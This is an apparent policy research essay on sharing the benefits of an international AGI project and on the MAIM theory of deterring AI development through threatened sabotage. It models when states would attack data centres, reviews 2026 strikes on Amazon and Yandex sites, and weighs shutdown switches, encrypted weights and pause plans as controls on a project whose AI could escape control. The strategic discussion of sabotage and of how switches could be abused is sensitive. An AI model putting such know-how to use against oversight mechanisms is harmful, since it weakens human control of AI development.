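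Leaving a rival independent could also harm the winner much more than paying it would. An independent China might restart its AGI programme, and a cautious winner might refuse to take that risk however rich it was. The argument that a rich winner would lose little by keeping its promises is therefore stronger for the dividend than for the promise to respect sovereignty, which matters far more to an outsider that fears domination.

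## How threats of sabotage and offers of a share affect each other

Besides accepting a share or racing, a state that doubts the members' promises can stay out and try to stop the project before it finishes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of such sabotage already restrains the United States and China. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first because the other could still destroy it.

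### What MAIM predicts

A country close to superintelligence might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and gain an advantage large enough to defeat even nuclear-armed countries. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine sensors that reveal the position of every nuclear submarine, or a missile defence that could stop a retaliatory strike. A rival government that expects either outcome has reason to disable the project while it still can.

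The most alarming sign would be an intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research. In the paper's example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. A rival six months behind would then trail by what used to be five years of progress.

A state could respond in escalating steps, starting with spying on the project, then covertly interfering with its training runs, then launching open cyber attacks. The next steps would be physical strikes on data centres or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, and say they are describing a form of deterrence, not recommending attacks.

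These threats will prevent attacks rather than cause them only if several conditions hold. Each government needs to know that the other is ready to act, and roughly what would provoke it, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. Each also needs a way to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers, preferably through inspections. Data centres should be far from cities, and terrorists and reckless states should be kept from getting AI chips.

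AI projects also have to remain vulnerable to sabotage. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach similar understandings not to fortify data centres. They also suggest "joint off-switches", which would let states stop a project together.

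The paper seems to take two views of joint projects. It rejects the "monopoly strategy", in which one project gains sole control of advanced AI, and lists a "CERN for AI" as a less popular variant. However, its detailed objections are to an American project. It argues that China would not sit and wait while the United States built superintelligence in a desert compound easily visible to satellites. The paper ends with the hope that states will eventually build superintelligence through a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" with "negotiated benefit-sharing".

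These two views are compatible if the problem with a monopoly is that the states able to attack it cannot supervise it. A consortium of America's allies would have the same problem, even though several governments would own it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain who would supervise their slower project or how states would divide the benefits, so they endorse a goal rather than a particular design.

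One proposal for domestic policy would distribute wealth to citizens and also give each of them a key that activates a portion of the country's computing power, because a government can later withhold the wealth. The same reasoning applies between states, and it favours giving outsiders some control over the project's computers as well as a dividend.

### Could a state rely on sabotage?

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable, including a clear red line, early warning, knowledge of who attacked, and weapons that survive to retaliate. They think Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) clearly lacks four of the seven and may lack the other three. For example, AI improves gradually, so whoever is ahead can advance in small steps, none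 of which seems worth a war.

Other states can also deter the saboteur. In 2018 the US government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these critics take the nuclear comparison too literally. A state under MAIM attacks to stop a project, not to punish an earlier attack, so it does not need weapons that survive a first strike. The threat of sabotage also deters whether or not anyone would know who carried it out, because the project could be lost either way. Red lines can be vague too. Nobody knows exactly how bad a cyber attack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold.

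This answers the points about retaliation and attribution but not the one about escalation, because a government that attacks first still has to worry about how its victim will respond.

In Tan's comparison, a nuclear power can wait because it can still retaliate after an attack, but a state that waits for its rival to finish AGI may have no way to respond. Such a state therefore has to decide whether to attack while the project is unfinished and its capabilities are uncertain.

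Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that governments could judge this well. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. A government might bomb a data centre that only ran cloud services, or fail to notice the project that mattered. Trying to find out more could also cause a crisis, because spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to steal its methods.

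Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND share this worry. They predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in a passage Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They also doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that stops its programme because of a threat loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it may as well keep going.

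Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, and that inspections and agreed escalation ladders would reduce the danger. Even a state determined to race would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down. They are right that governments would be afraid even without MAIM. But a government that has publicly committed to attacking in ambiguous circumstances, and prepared for it, will probably find it easier to order an attack.

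Sabotage might also only delay a project, as David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). His example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges but probably affected only about 11% of those it could have. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects and both keep making progress. A delay is a mild penalty for a state that hopes to dominate the world, so its rival would need to threaten something worse, with a much greater risk of war.

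Abecassis also finds the argument about inspections circular. States are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. He would draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the construction of large data centres, which outsiders can see. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. They accept, however, that transparency could also support earlier red lines.

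In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would take actions that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. A reader who did the same exercise got about 60% for milder forms of sabotage and 17% for extreme ones. These are guesses, but if they are roughly right, neither country could safely assume that sabotage would work or that it would fail.

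### How an offer changes the decision to attack

Most of this debate assumes that a state can only race, attack or give in. Abecassis calls for research on combining threats with promises to share benefits, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) mentions benefit-sharing as a possible way out of a standoff. The accept-or-race model gives a rough idea of how such threats and promises would interact.

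In that model, a state gets −65 if the project finishes and the members dominate it. Suppose the state stays out and attacks the project, which costs it 10 in escalation. With probability *d* the attack stops the project and returns the state to today's situation, worth 0. Sabotage is then worth

−65(1 − *d*) − 10.

For an outsider with 80% confidence in the members, accepting a 1% share is worth −28.3, so sabotage is better only if its chance of success is above about 72%.

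| The state's alternative to sabotage | Value | Sabotage pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| No offer, and the state does nothing | −65.0 | 15% |
| 1% share, 50% confidence | −42.1 | 51% |
| 1% share, 80% confidence | −28.3 | 72% |
| 5% share, 80% confidence | −25.4 | 76% |
| 1% share, 90% confidence | −23.7 | 79% |

A state with no offer has so little to lose that it should attack even if the attack will probably fail. A fairly credible offer makes the same attack a bad idea unless it is very likely to succeed. As with racing, the promise not to dominate the state matters far more than the dividend, so an offer the state only half believes deters much less.

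The value of *d* is the chance that an attack stops the project for good. If an attack had a 90% chance of disabling the project, but the members then rebuilt and finished it half the time, *d* would be 45%. A state with 80% confidence in the members would prefer the share, whereas a state with no offer would still attack. If Abecassis is right that sabotage mostly causes delay, a credible offer should therefore prevent most attacks.

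The result also depends on how much a state expects to lose from escalation. If it thought nobody would retaliate, it would attack given a 56% chance of success, despite the 1% offer. If it expected a loss of more than 28.3 from escalation, it would not attack even if success were certain. The model leaves out the possibility that a state races and sabotages at the same time, as players did in Abecassis's war games.

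### Threats as a reason for the leader to share

Forethought lists threats of attack as one reason the United States might join an international project. The model suggests that such threats could work even if the attacks would probably fail.

Suppose a rival has given up racing but might sabotage the leader. If the leader finishes alone, it gets 65, after paying the cost of 5. If sabotage stops it, it gets −5. An attack costs the leader 10 in escalation as well, so going ahead alone is worth 55 − 70*d*. Sharing the prize and ending the threat is worth 65 − 90*s*, where *s* is the share it gives away. The leader should therefore be willing to give up as much as

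(10 + 70*d*)/90.

That is about 27% of the prize if the attack has a 20% chance of success, and 50% if it has an even chance. The leader also has to believe that the rival would attack. Without an offer, the leader has good reason to, since the rival would gain from any attack with more than a 15% chance of success.

However, a leader under threat could offer a mutual slowdown instead of a share of the benefits. Wildeford and Delaney describe this as the settlement MAIM is supposed to produce, in which both countries limit their AI development and the balance of power stays the same. Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange, because a government that fears superintelligence enough to attack an American project should also be wary of building it.

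The bargain stops only the outsider from building AGI, so a rival strong enough to enforce a slowdown by threatening sabotage would have little reason to settle for 1% of the profits. Such threats may therefore make the leader more willing to negotiate but the rival less willing to accept the deal Forethought describes.

### Threats as security for payment

An outsider could also accept the share but keep its ability to attack, in case the members break their promises. Suppose it had a 50% chance of stopping them once they started to cheat. Being cheated would then be worth −42.5 instead of −65, and the value of accepting would rise from −28.3 to −23.8. Raising the outsider's confidence in the members from 80% to 90% would help it about as much. The members would also gain less from cheating, so they might be less likely to try.

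Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that deterrence is a natural path to cooperation on limiting AI, because wary rivals are unlikely to accept voluntary limits unless they can detect violations and stop them. If this is right, an outsider would be giving up too much if it gave up its AI programme and its means of sabotage at the same time.

The threat of sabotage protects outsiders best while the project is unfinished, because once members have superintelligence, they might be able to block an attack. An outsider could therefore use the threat to obtain inspections, advance payments or a pause at an agreed stage of development, but would find it much harder to use it to collect dividends 20 years later.

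### Good standing as a price on sabotage

Under Forethought's draft, a country that attacks members loses its good standing, so the share also gives countries something to lose by committing sabotage. Most of that loss would be trade and protection rather than the dividend.

But the members can only punish a country if they know it was responsible. MAIM may work even if the sabotage is anonymous, but an anonymous saboteur could keep collecting its share. If the members had a one-in-three chance of identifying the attacker, the expected penalty would fall by two-thirds. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, so an attacker might get an innocent country expelled.

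The draft's rule also conflicts with using threats to hold members to their promises. It has no exception for a country that attacks because the members have broken the agreement, so an outsider that attacked to enforce its rights would lose them. It is also unclear whether hacking the project just to monitor it counts as a cyber attack. Barnett and Scher point out that nuclear treaties relied partly on each side's own surveillance, and an AGI treaty could similarly permit some spying.

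A better rule would have an independent body decide whether the members had cheated before the attack, and would suspend the penalty if they had. It should also let a country regain its good standing, because a country that has permanently lost its benefits has one less reason not to attack again.

The formula for dividing the share does not depend on who is able to attack. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot compete in AI. Russia has about 144 million people, so it would get about 0.12% of the project, or $1.2 billion from a $1 trillion distribution, which is about an eighth of China's payment. The members could offer Russia more, but other governments would learn that they could raise their own payments by preparing to attack.

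Guarantees about how the members use AI would avoid this problem, because the members could give them to every country. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using controls built into AI hardware to assure other states that a country's AI development will not undermine their nuclear deterrents. If such controls worked and Russia could verify them, Russia would probably value them more than receiving $1.2 billion a year.

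### Strong security looks like a bid for dominance

MAIM depends on projects that rivals can disable, but Forethought's draft calls for models that even a state-level cyber attack cannot steal. The members have good reason to want this, since a thief might run the model recklessly or use it to build something more dangerous. However, many of the measures that keep out thieves also keep out a government that wants to stop the project.

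Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state hardens its AI development and refuses to negotiate or allow inspections, its rivals can see this as confirming its "belligerent intentions". Forethought's project would be especially likely to alarm rivals because it aims to get "decisively ahead" of them, and under MAIM, a large gap in capability leads a rival to attack.

Hardening also gives rivals a reason to act early. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that underground data centres would take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones and would bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. A rival that saw excavation begin would know that the project was about to become harder to stop.

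One compromise is to make security strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists but weak enough for major powers to watch the project and interfere with it. Barnett and Scher think MAIM largely depends on this, but are unsure whether real projects would have the right level of security. That level would be difficult to maintain, because a state that can get into a project's computers to disrupt them may also be able to copy the weights, and criminals could become better hackers as AI improves.

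*Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence would be dangerously unstable if a project could withstand every attack except missiles. Delaney adds that the United States apparently could not tell whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead, so even a limited strike on a data centre could start a nuclear war.

Some researchers at RAND would therefore accept the hardening and give up the threats. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also protect, duplicate and disperse its AI infrastructure, so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) similarly proposes deterring conflict by making American AI more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

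This approach would suit a consortium with strong security, but it works only if outsiders do not fear what the consortium is building. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single advance lets one country dominate others. If he is right, outsiders can tolerate a well-protected project, but they also have less need for a deal with it. If an intelligence explosion is possible, a protected project and a promise not to attack would leave outsiders relying only on the members' word.

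Shutdown switches could resolve some of this conflict. The project could protect its weights from theft while giving an outside state a way to turn off its data centres. Suppose an outsider's switch would work 95% of the time if the members cheated, and using it would lead to a loss of only 2 from escalation. A 1% share would then be worth −16.3 to the outsider at 80% confidence, and sabotage would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 90%. Without a switch, raising the share from 1% to 5% only moves that threshold from 72% to 76%.

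A switch would help an outsider only if the outsider noticed the cheating in time and the members could not move their work to data centres without switches. Forethought's draft would give switches only to founding members, which leaves out the states most likely to resort to sabotage.

### Who should be inside?

The members could also reduce the threat of sabotage by admitting the states that might carry it out.

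| Members | Potential attackers left outside | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and its allies | China, Russia and others | Outsiders may see a bid for dominance |
| The same countries and China | Russia and others | China may own shares but have no real control |
| Every state able to sabotage the project | None at the start | Many vetoes and many possible leaks |

A project that included only allies would be the quickest to set up and probably the best at keeping secrets. An attack on it would be an attack on several governments, so escalation would do more harm to the attacker. If that harm doubled to 20 in the model, sabotage would be worthwhile only with a chance of success above 87%. But China would have the most to fear from this project, and would have to judge its members' intentions from outside.

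The two countries might also already be fighting. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun. At that point a dividend would hardly influence China's decision.

If China bought a share of the project, attacking it would damage China's own investment. China would also learn much more about the project, so it would be less likely to attack because of a false alarm. However, under Forethought's draft, a buyer of shares like China would have no switch, and the founders could outvote it and, in the worst case, use the finished system against it. China would then have much the same reason to sabotage the project as before, and might find sabotage easier because it had people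 inside.

Membership would remove that reason only if China had a switch of its own or a veto over decrypting the weights. Even then, a joint American and Chinese project could frighten Russia more than a purely American one, because the two strongest AI powers would no longer balance each other. Hendrycks and Khoja think that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' AI or stealing their best models.

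A project that included every possible saboteur would be closest to the supervised recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for, since any state able to stop it by force could instead shut it down with a switch. But a state could also use its switch to extract concessions. Suppose nine states held switches, as many as have nuclear weapons, and each had an independent 5% chance per year of shutting the project down for reasons unrelated to safety. The chance of a shutdown each year would be 37%. Requiring two states to act together would reduce this to about 7%, but a state that could not find a partner might go back to planning sabotage.

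The list of members would also keep growing as more countries learned to carry out sophisticated cyber attacks. A country could earn a place by developing the ability to do harm. Other governments would never trust some of the candidates, such as North Korea, with a powerful model. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep even AI chips away from such states.

The best compromise seems to be to admit China with a switch of its own and offer Russia a share, inspections and guarantees about its nuclear deterrent. This would satisfy China, the rival with the most to lose from an American monopoly, while adding only one more veto. The United States would strongly dislike giving China that veto, and would probably agree only if it thought China could otherwise stop the project by force. In the model, even a 20% chance of successful sabotage would justify giving up about a quarter of the prize, although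 a government that values control more than income might still refuse.

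## Whether a shared project removes targets or concentrates them

Merging national projects leaves fewer targets that a state has reason to attack, which mostly reduces the danger. But even a project that admitted China would leave some possible attackers outside, and they would have one project to stop instead of several. How easily they could stop it depends on how the members build it, and especially on who can switch it off.

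### One project or three

Suppose each attack has an 80% chance of disabling its target. A state that wanted to stop AGI altogether would succeed 80% of the time against a single project. Against three independent projects, all three attacks would have to succeed, and the chance of that would be 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51%.

In the accept-or-race model, this difference can decide whether a state attacks. An outsider with a 1% share and 80% confidence that the members will keep their promises attacks only if its chance of success is above about 72%. It would therefore attack a lone project but not three, assuming all three made it the same offer and escalation would be equally harmful in both cases. To prevent an attack, the outsider's confidence would have to be about 92% with a lone project, but only 51% with three.

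Three projects would rarely be fully independent, though. They would buy chips from the same few manufacturers and use much of the same software, so one failure could affect them all. If a common cause determined all three outcomes half the time, the attacker's chance of stopping all three projects would rise from 51% to about 66%.

Merging several projects into one makes the work easier to stop, but it also makes theft of model weights less likely, because a thief has fewer projects to target. If three projects each independently have a 20% chance of having their weights stolen, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 49%, compared with 20% for a single project.

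Being easy to stop is partly an advantage. If the project were losing control of its AI, nearly everyone would want a way to halt it, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on projects staying vulnerable to sabotage. But an attacker with bad motives could exploit the same vulnerability just as easily.

The main advantage of a merger is that it removes reasons to attack. With three rival national projects, there are six possible attacks, since each project could attack the other two. If each attack had an independent 10% chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 47%. Merging all three would leave the builders with no rivals to attack, so only outsiders would still have a motive.

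The advantage is much smaller if a strong rival stays out. Merging two of the three projects leaves two possible attacks, which at 10% each gives a 19% chance of at least one. But the merged project would have more chips and a longer lead, so the remaining rival would have more to fear from it and more to gain by stopping it. If each side became twice as likely to attack, the chance of at least one attack would be 36%, not far below the original 47%. A coalition of America's allies that leaves China out is a merger of this kind.

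### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Recent wars give some evidence about how easily an attacker could stop a project. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative total of 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October 2026. Russia aimed some of its first cruise missiles at Ukrainian government data centres in 2022, but such attacks became much more common in 2026.

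On March 1, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain when one landed nearby (Fortune, 2026). Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that a failure in one leaves the others running. But the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Separate buildings protect against fires and power cuts, but not against an enemy that can hit several on the same day.

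Six months later, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon still could not recover the data held only in one of the Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy.

In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones. A few days later Ukraine hit a fourth, which Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. The sites accounted for about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Most services were running again within weeks, but full repairs could take six months, and Yandex permanently lost about 3% of the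 affected cloud customers' data.

Ukraine struck the sites that housed Yandex's three supercomputers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* points out that the supercomputers run on American Nvidia chips, which Russia cannot easily replace. It argues that data centres are hard to defend because they are large and cannot move, and hard to replace because they take so much money and labour to build.

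An AGI project's hardware is much more exposed than its information. The weights of a large model fit on a hard drive, so the project could keep copies in several countries and lose only time if one site burned down. A spare set of chips would cost much more.

The attacks are much weaker evidence about whether China would strike an American data centre in peacetime. The confirmed strikes took place during wars already under way, at sites within range of the attacker's drones, and none stopped a frontier training run. The closest case outside a war is an attempted arson at a data centre in Vilnius in October, which Lithuania's prime minister blamed on Russia. CEOBS thinks the more likely target was Starlink equipment.

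But the threat of war alone can change where companies build. The Stargate campus in the Emirates began as a plan for a ten-square-mile AI site. Iran has explicitly threatened it, and the plan is now reportedly under review. A joint project would have to consider the same risk in every country that offered to host it.

### One site or many

MAGIC would keep advanced AI research in a single institution, whereas Forethought's draft would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and divide the rest among the other founders. Forethought chose the United States for half because this is politically feasible, electricity is cheaper there and the power supply is easier to expand, so the arrangement is not mainly a defence against attack.

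Spreading the chips across several sites would still help. Suppose the project had ten equal sites and an attacker hit them all, with an 80% chance of destroying each. The chance of losing every site would be only 11%, compared with 80% if all the chips were in one place. On average, though, the project would lose 80% of its computing power. If algorithms kept becoming six times as efficient each year, it would need about 11 months to make up for that loss.

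The attacker would also have to start a much larger conflict. It could destroy a single laboratory with one strike on one country, but hitting every site in Forethought's project could mean attacking nine countries. Hitting only the American half would set the project back by less than five months, which is probably not worth a war with the United States unless the attacker thinks the project is about to gain a decisive lead.

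Dispersal also makes training less efficient, because computers at distant sites have to keep exchanging updates while they train one model. Each site that holds the weights is also another place to steal them from. If each site had an independent 2% chance of losing them, the chance of at least one theft across ten sites would be 18%. The project could reduce this risk by keeping its newest weights at only two or three sites, but an attacker would then need to find and hit only those.

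Some of the founding countries are also less suited to hosting data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI data centres to be far from cities, so that an attack would not kill many people. The United States, Canada and Australia have plenty of empty land, but the Netherlands and South Korea do not.

Burying the data centres would not solve the problem, even if the members could afford it. Besides estimating the cost and delay, Hendrycks and colleagues say an underground site would be prohibitively difficult to adapt if it later needed ten times as many chips. Since Forethought wants much larger training runs, an underground project might have to give up either its protection or its lead.

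### What dispersal does not protect

Ten data centres that run the same software share its flaws. If someone tampered with the project's code or data, every site could produce a worse model. The members might not realise why, because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong.

Separate projects have an advantage here, because each can compare its results with the others'. If one company's models stopped improving while two competitors' models improved as expected, the company would know to look for a cause. A joint project could recreate some of this by hiring two contractors and having them work from separate code. Forethought's draft allows the project to hire more than one company, although it does not give this as a reason. The second team would require a lot of money and talent, but a project with a monopoly has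 more time to check its own work.

Vetting staff is a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues write that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Excluding them all would send much of that talent abroad. A joint project would make vetting harder still. One of its attractions is that it could recruit from every member country, but nine governments would then have to trust each other's background checks.

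Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that security good enough to stop the most capable states is implausible. They would aim instead to keep out terrorists and insiders who want to release the weights for ideological reasons. If they are right, Forethought's project could not meet its own security standard, and its members would need a plan for what to do after a theft.

Consolidation changes the vulnerability of the chip supply less than that of other targets. Every frontier developer outside China already depends on TSMC in Taiwan, so a war over the island would hurt three separate projects about as much as one, even if no data centre were attacked. The projects could keep using their existing chips but could not expand or replace losses, which would make any attack on a data centre more damaging. A joint project could pay for factories in its member countries more easily than a single company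 could, but new factories take years to build.

### Would shared losses deter an attacker?

An attack on a joint project would harm several governments at once, along with every country that received income or services from it. This gives a joint project much more protection than a national one, which is one of the better arguments for sharing ownership widely.

The additional owners may not deter China much. Most of the other founders in Forethought's draft are already American allies, and China would expect the United States to respond to an attack on its own territory whoever owned the computers. Outsiders who receive income from the project add a further deterrent. If the project distributed $1 trillion a year, the countries in good standing would receive $100 billion of it, and a successful attack would put all of that at risk. China itself would lose less than $10 billion, which is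 trivial for its economy. Angering some 180 other governments, many of them important trading partners, would matter far more.

The accept-or-race model helps estimate which states this could deter. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of success, and let *C* be the total harm to the attacker, including retaliation and lost trade. Attacking is then worth −13 − *C*. Accepting a 1% share is worth −28.3 to a state that is 80% confident in the members, so that state does not attack if *C* is above about 15. The model has so far set *C* at 10, and the anger of other countries could plausibly add another 5.

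A state certain that the members will dominate it gets −65 from doing nothing. It would attack unless *C* were above 52, more than the 50 points the model assigns to living under domination. Lost dividends and angry trading partners could hardly raise *C* that high, so only the prospect of a very destructive war would deter such a state. Shared losses therefore protect the project best against governments that already partly trust it.

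This year's attacks also give some reason for doubt. Civilian use did not protect the Yandex sites, which supported email, payments and navigation for ordinary Russians, or the Amazon sites, which supported banking and payments in the Gulf (Kahn, 2026). The comparison with a shared project is imperfect, because Ukraine did not depend on Yandex, whereas a country in good standing with the project would be attacking a source of its own income. But Iran's Revolutionary Guard justified its strikes by accusing Amazon of supporting the American military, and an AGI project that did any military work would invite the same accusation.

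Most of the outsiders' income would arrive only after the project had built AGI, but those who fear domination have the strongest reason to attack before then, when other countries would have little to lose from an attack. The members could gain some protection sooner by selling access to earlier models while they worked on the next ones. Even then, other governments might sympathise with an attacker if they feared the project too.

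The members might be tempted to increase the shared losses by running hospitals' and banks' software in the same buildings as the training runs. This would use civilians as a shield. It would also defeat one of MAIM's safeguards, because an attacker could no longer spare the data centres that serve ordinary customers. Two of the Yandex sites that Ukraine hit already combined AI work with everyday cloud services.

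### Who can press the switch

A state that can turn the project off has less need to bomb it, but Forethought's draft does not specify whether one founding country could use the shutdown switches alone.

If any one of the nine founders could halt the project with its own switch, the switches would become targets. Suppose each founder had a 3% chance in a given year of misusing its switch or losing control of it to an intruder. The chance of at least one wrongful stop that year would be 1 − 0.97<sup>9</sup>, or about 24%. An outside state that wanted to halt the project could target the founder with the weakest security.

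Requiring several founders to act together would reduce this risk, but it would also make the switches less effective at stopping the United States from seizing the project, which is their main purpose. Suppose the United States tried to seize it, and each of the other eight founders had an even chance of noticing in time and being willing to act.

| Founders needed for a stop | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance of stopping a US seizure |
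|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 85.5% |
| 5 | Almost none | 36.3% |

Requiring two founders to sign looks much better than requiring one, and requiring a majority looks far too demanding. But the table treats the founders as independent. If all nine switches had the same design, an intruder who found a flaw in one could perhaps use several, and the second signature would add little protection. Allies might also all back down if Washington threatened them.

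The encrypted weights involve a related trade-off. Six of the nine founders have to agree before anyone can decrypt them, so the weights are useless if four refuse, or if four lose their pieces of the key and have no backups. A thief would need six pieces, but someone who only wanted to keep the project from using its model would need to destroy or withhold four. The number of founders needed to decrypt the weights and the number needed to block decryption always add up to ten, so raising the first to seven would make theft harder but would let three founders block the model.

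Refusing to decrypt the weights would prevent new copies of the model from starting, but it would not stop copies that were already running. The switches would stop those, so the two controls complement each other.

### Making a joint stop deliberate

Hendrycks and colleagues say almost nothing about how their joint off-switches would work, including who would hold them and how many states would have to agree.

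One extension of MAIM would have an international body gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a few secure sites, far from cities, and supervise all advanced AI development there. If a member broke the rules, the body could cut off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. A minority of the member states, perhaps 30%, could shut the computers down remotely. The threshold would be low enough that a majority could not shield a dangerous project, but high enough that a few states could not abuse the shutdown power. If someone captured the body, states with suitable weapons could still destroy the sites.

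This plan accepts concentration and tries to make it safe by giving many states a way to stop the work without violence. That seems a better answer to sabotage than trying to make the project invulnerable. With nine founders, a 30% threshold would mean three states, which does fairly well in the table above. With 100 members it would mean 30, and it is hard to imagine 30 governments agreeing within days during an intelligence explosion. The last resort is also less equally available than the switch, because only a few powerful states could destroy a distant data centre. Sites that members can destroy are also vulnerable to attack by non-members.

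*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which is about a project run by the US government, suggests a way to make halting a training run quick but hard to abuse. Any member of the technical staff could order a halt, which a designated official would carry out. The staff member would have to justify the order to the project's risk and compliance teams within about an hour, and the board would have to approve a long pause. To resume, the technical teams would have to show the board that continuing was safe. One risk, acknowledged in a footnote, is that a saboteur could pose as a worried employee. According to the report, letting staff only request a pause would reduce that risk but might be too slow if an AI became dangerous within hours.

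The same idea could apply to founding governments. Any one of them might be able to stop the project for three days, but a month-long stop would need two governments and a longer one would need more. If each of nine founders had a 3% chance of misusing this power in a given year, the project would lose less than one day a year on average to wrongful three-day stops. A founder that saw the United States seizing the data centres could shut them down at once and use the three days to persuade a second founder to extend the stop. The treaty would have to limit repeated stops, or one government could keep the project closed by pressing its switch every third day.

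A non-member that feared domination might accept a three-day switch more readily than no switch. But it would still need to find a partner among states it does not fully trust. If China joined and the other members all sided with the United States, China's switch would only delay its defeat. China would need the power to stop the project alone for long enough to matter, which brings back the risk of extortion.

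A remote switch also conflicts with *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which recommends disconnecting the data centres from outside networks. Under that plan, even the president would have to order a halt through the designated official on the site. A switch that the German chancellor could use from Berlin would need some connection to a data centre in Texas, and every such connection is a possible way in for an intruder. The founders could instead station their own officials at each site, but the host country's soldiers could remove them in a seizure. A safer version might require each founder's official to keep approving the work, so that the computers would stop if an official disappeared. That would protect against a seizure but make accidental stops more common.

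### Planning for a threat

Switches would help only if the members knew when to use them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends detailed plans for five crises: a long safety pause, a threat of war over the project, evidence that China has built AGI or is about to, theft of the weights, and an attempted coup by people inside the project. It recommends making these plans as detailed as the one the United States kept for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. It also recommends separating the planners from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.

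A joint project would need the same plans, but nine governments would have to agree on them. If China threatened to attack a data centre in Japan, Japan might want to stop training while the United States wanted to continue. If any founder could impose a short pause, Japan could do so and give the other members a few days to negotiate, but China would learn that threatening the most exposed member works.

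The members might avoid teaching that lesson by adapting the plan for a safety pause, in which the United States would tell China that it had stopped, preferably show evidence of the dangerous capability it had found, and begin treaty talks. A joint project could commit in advance to similar pauses at stages the members chose, such as before letting AI systems take over most AI research, and could invite outsiders to confirm each one. An outsider that knew when the next pause was due would have less reason to attack before it, and the members would not have to stop in response to a threat.
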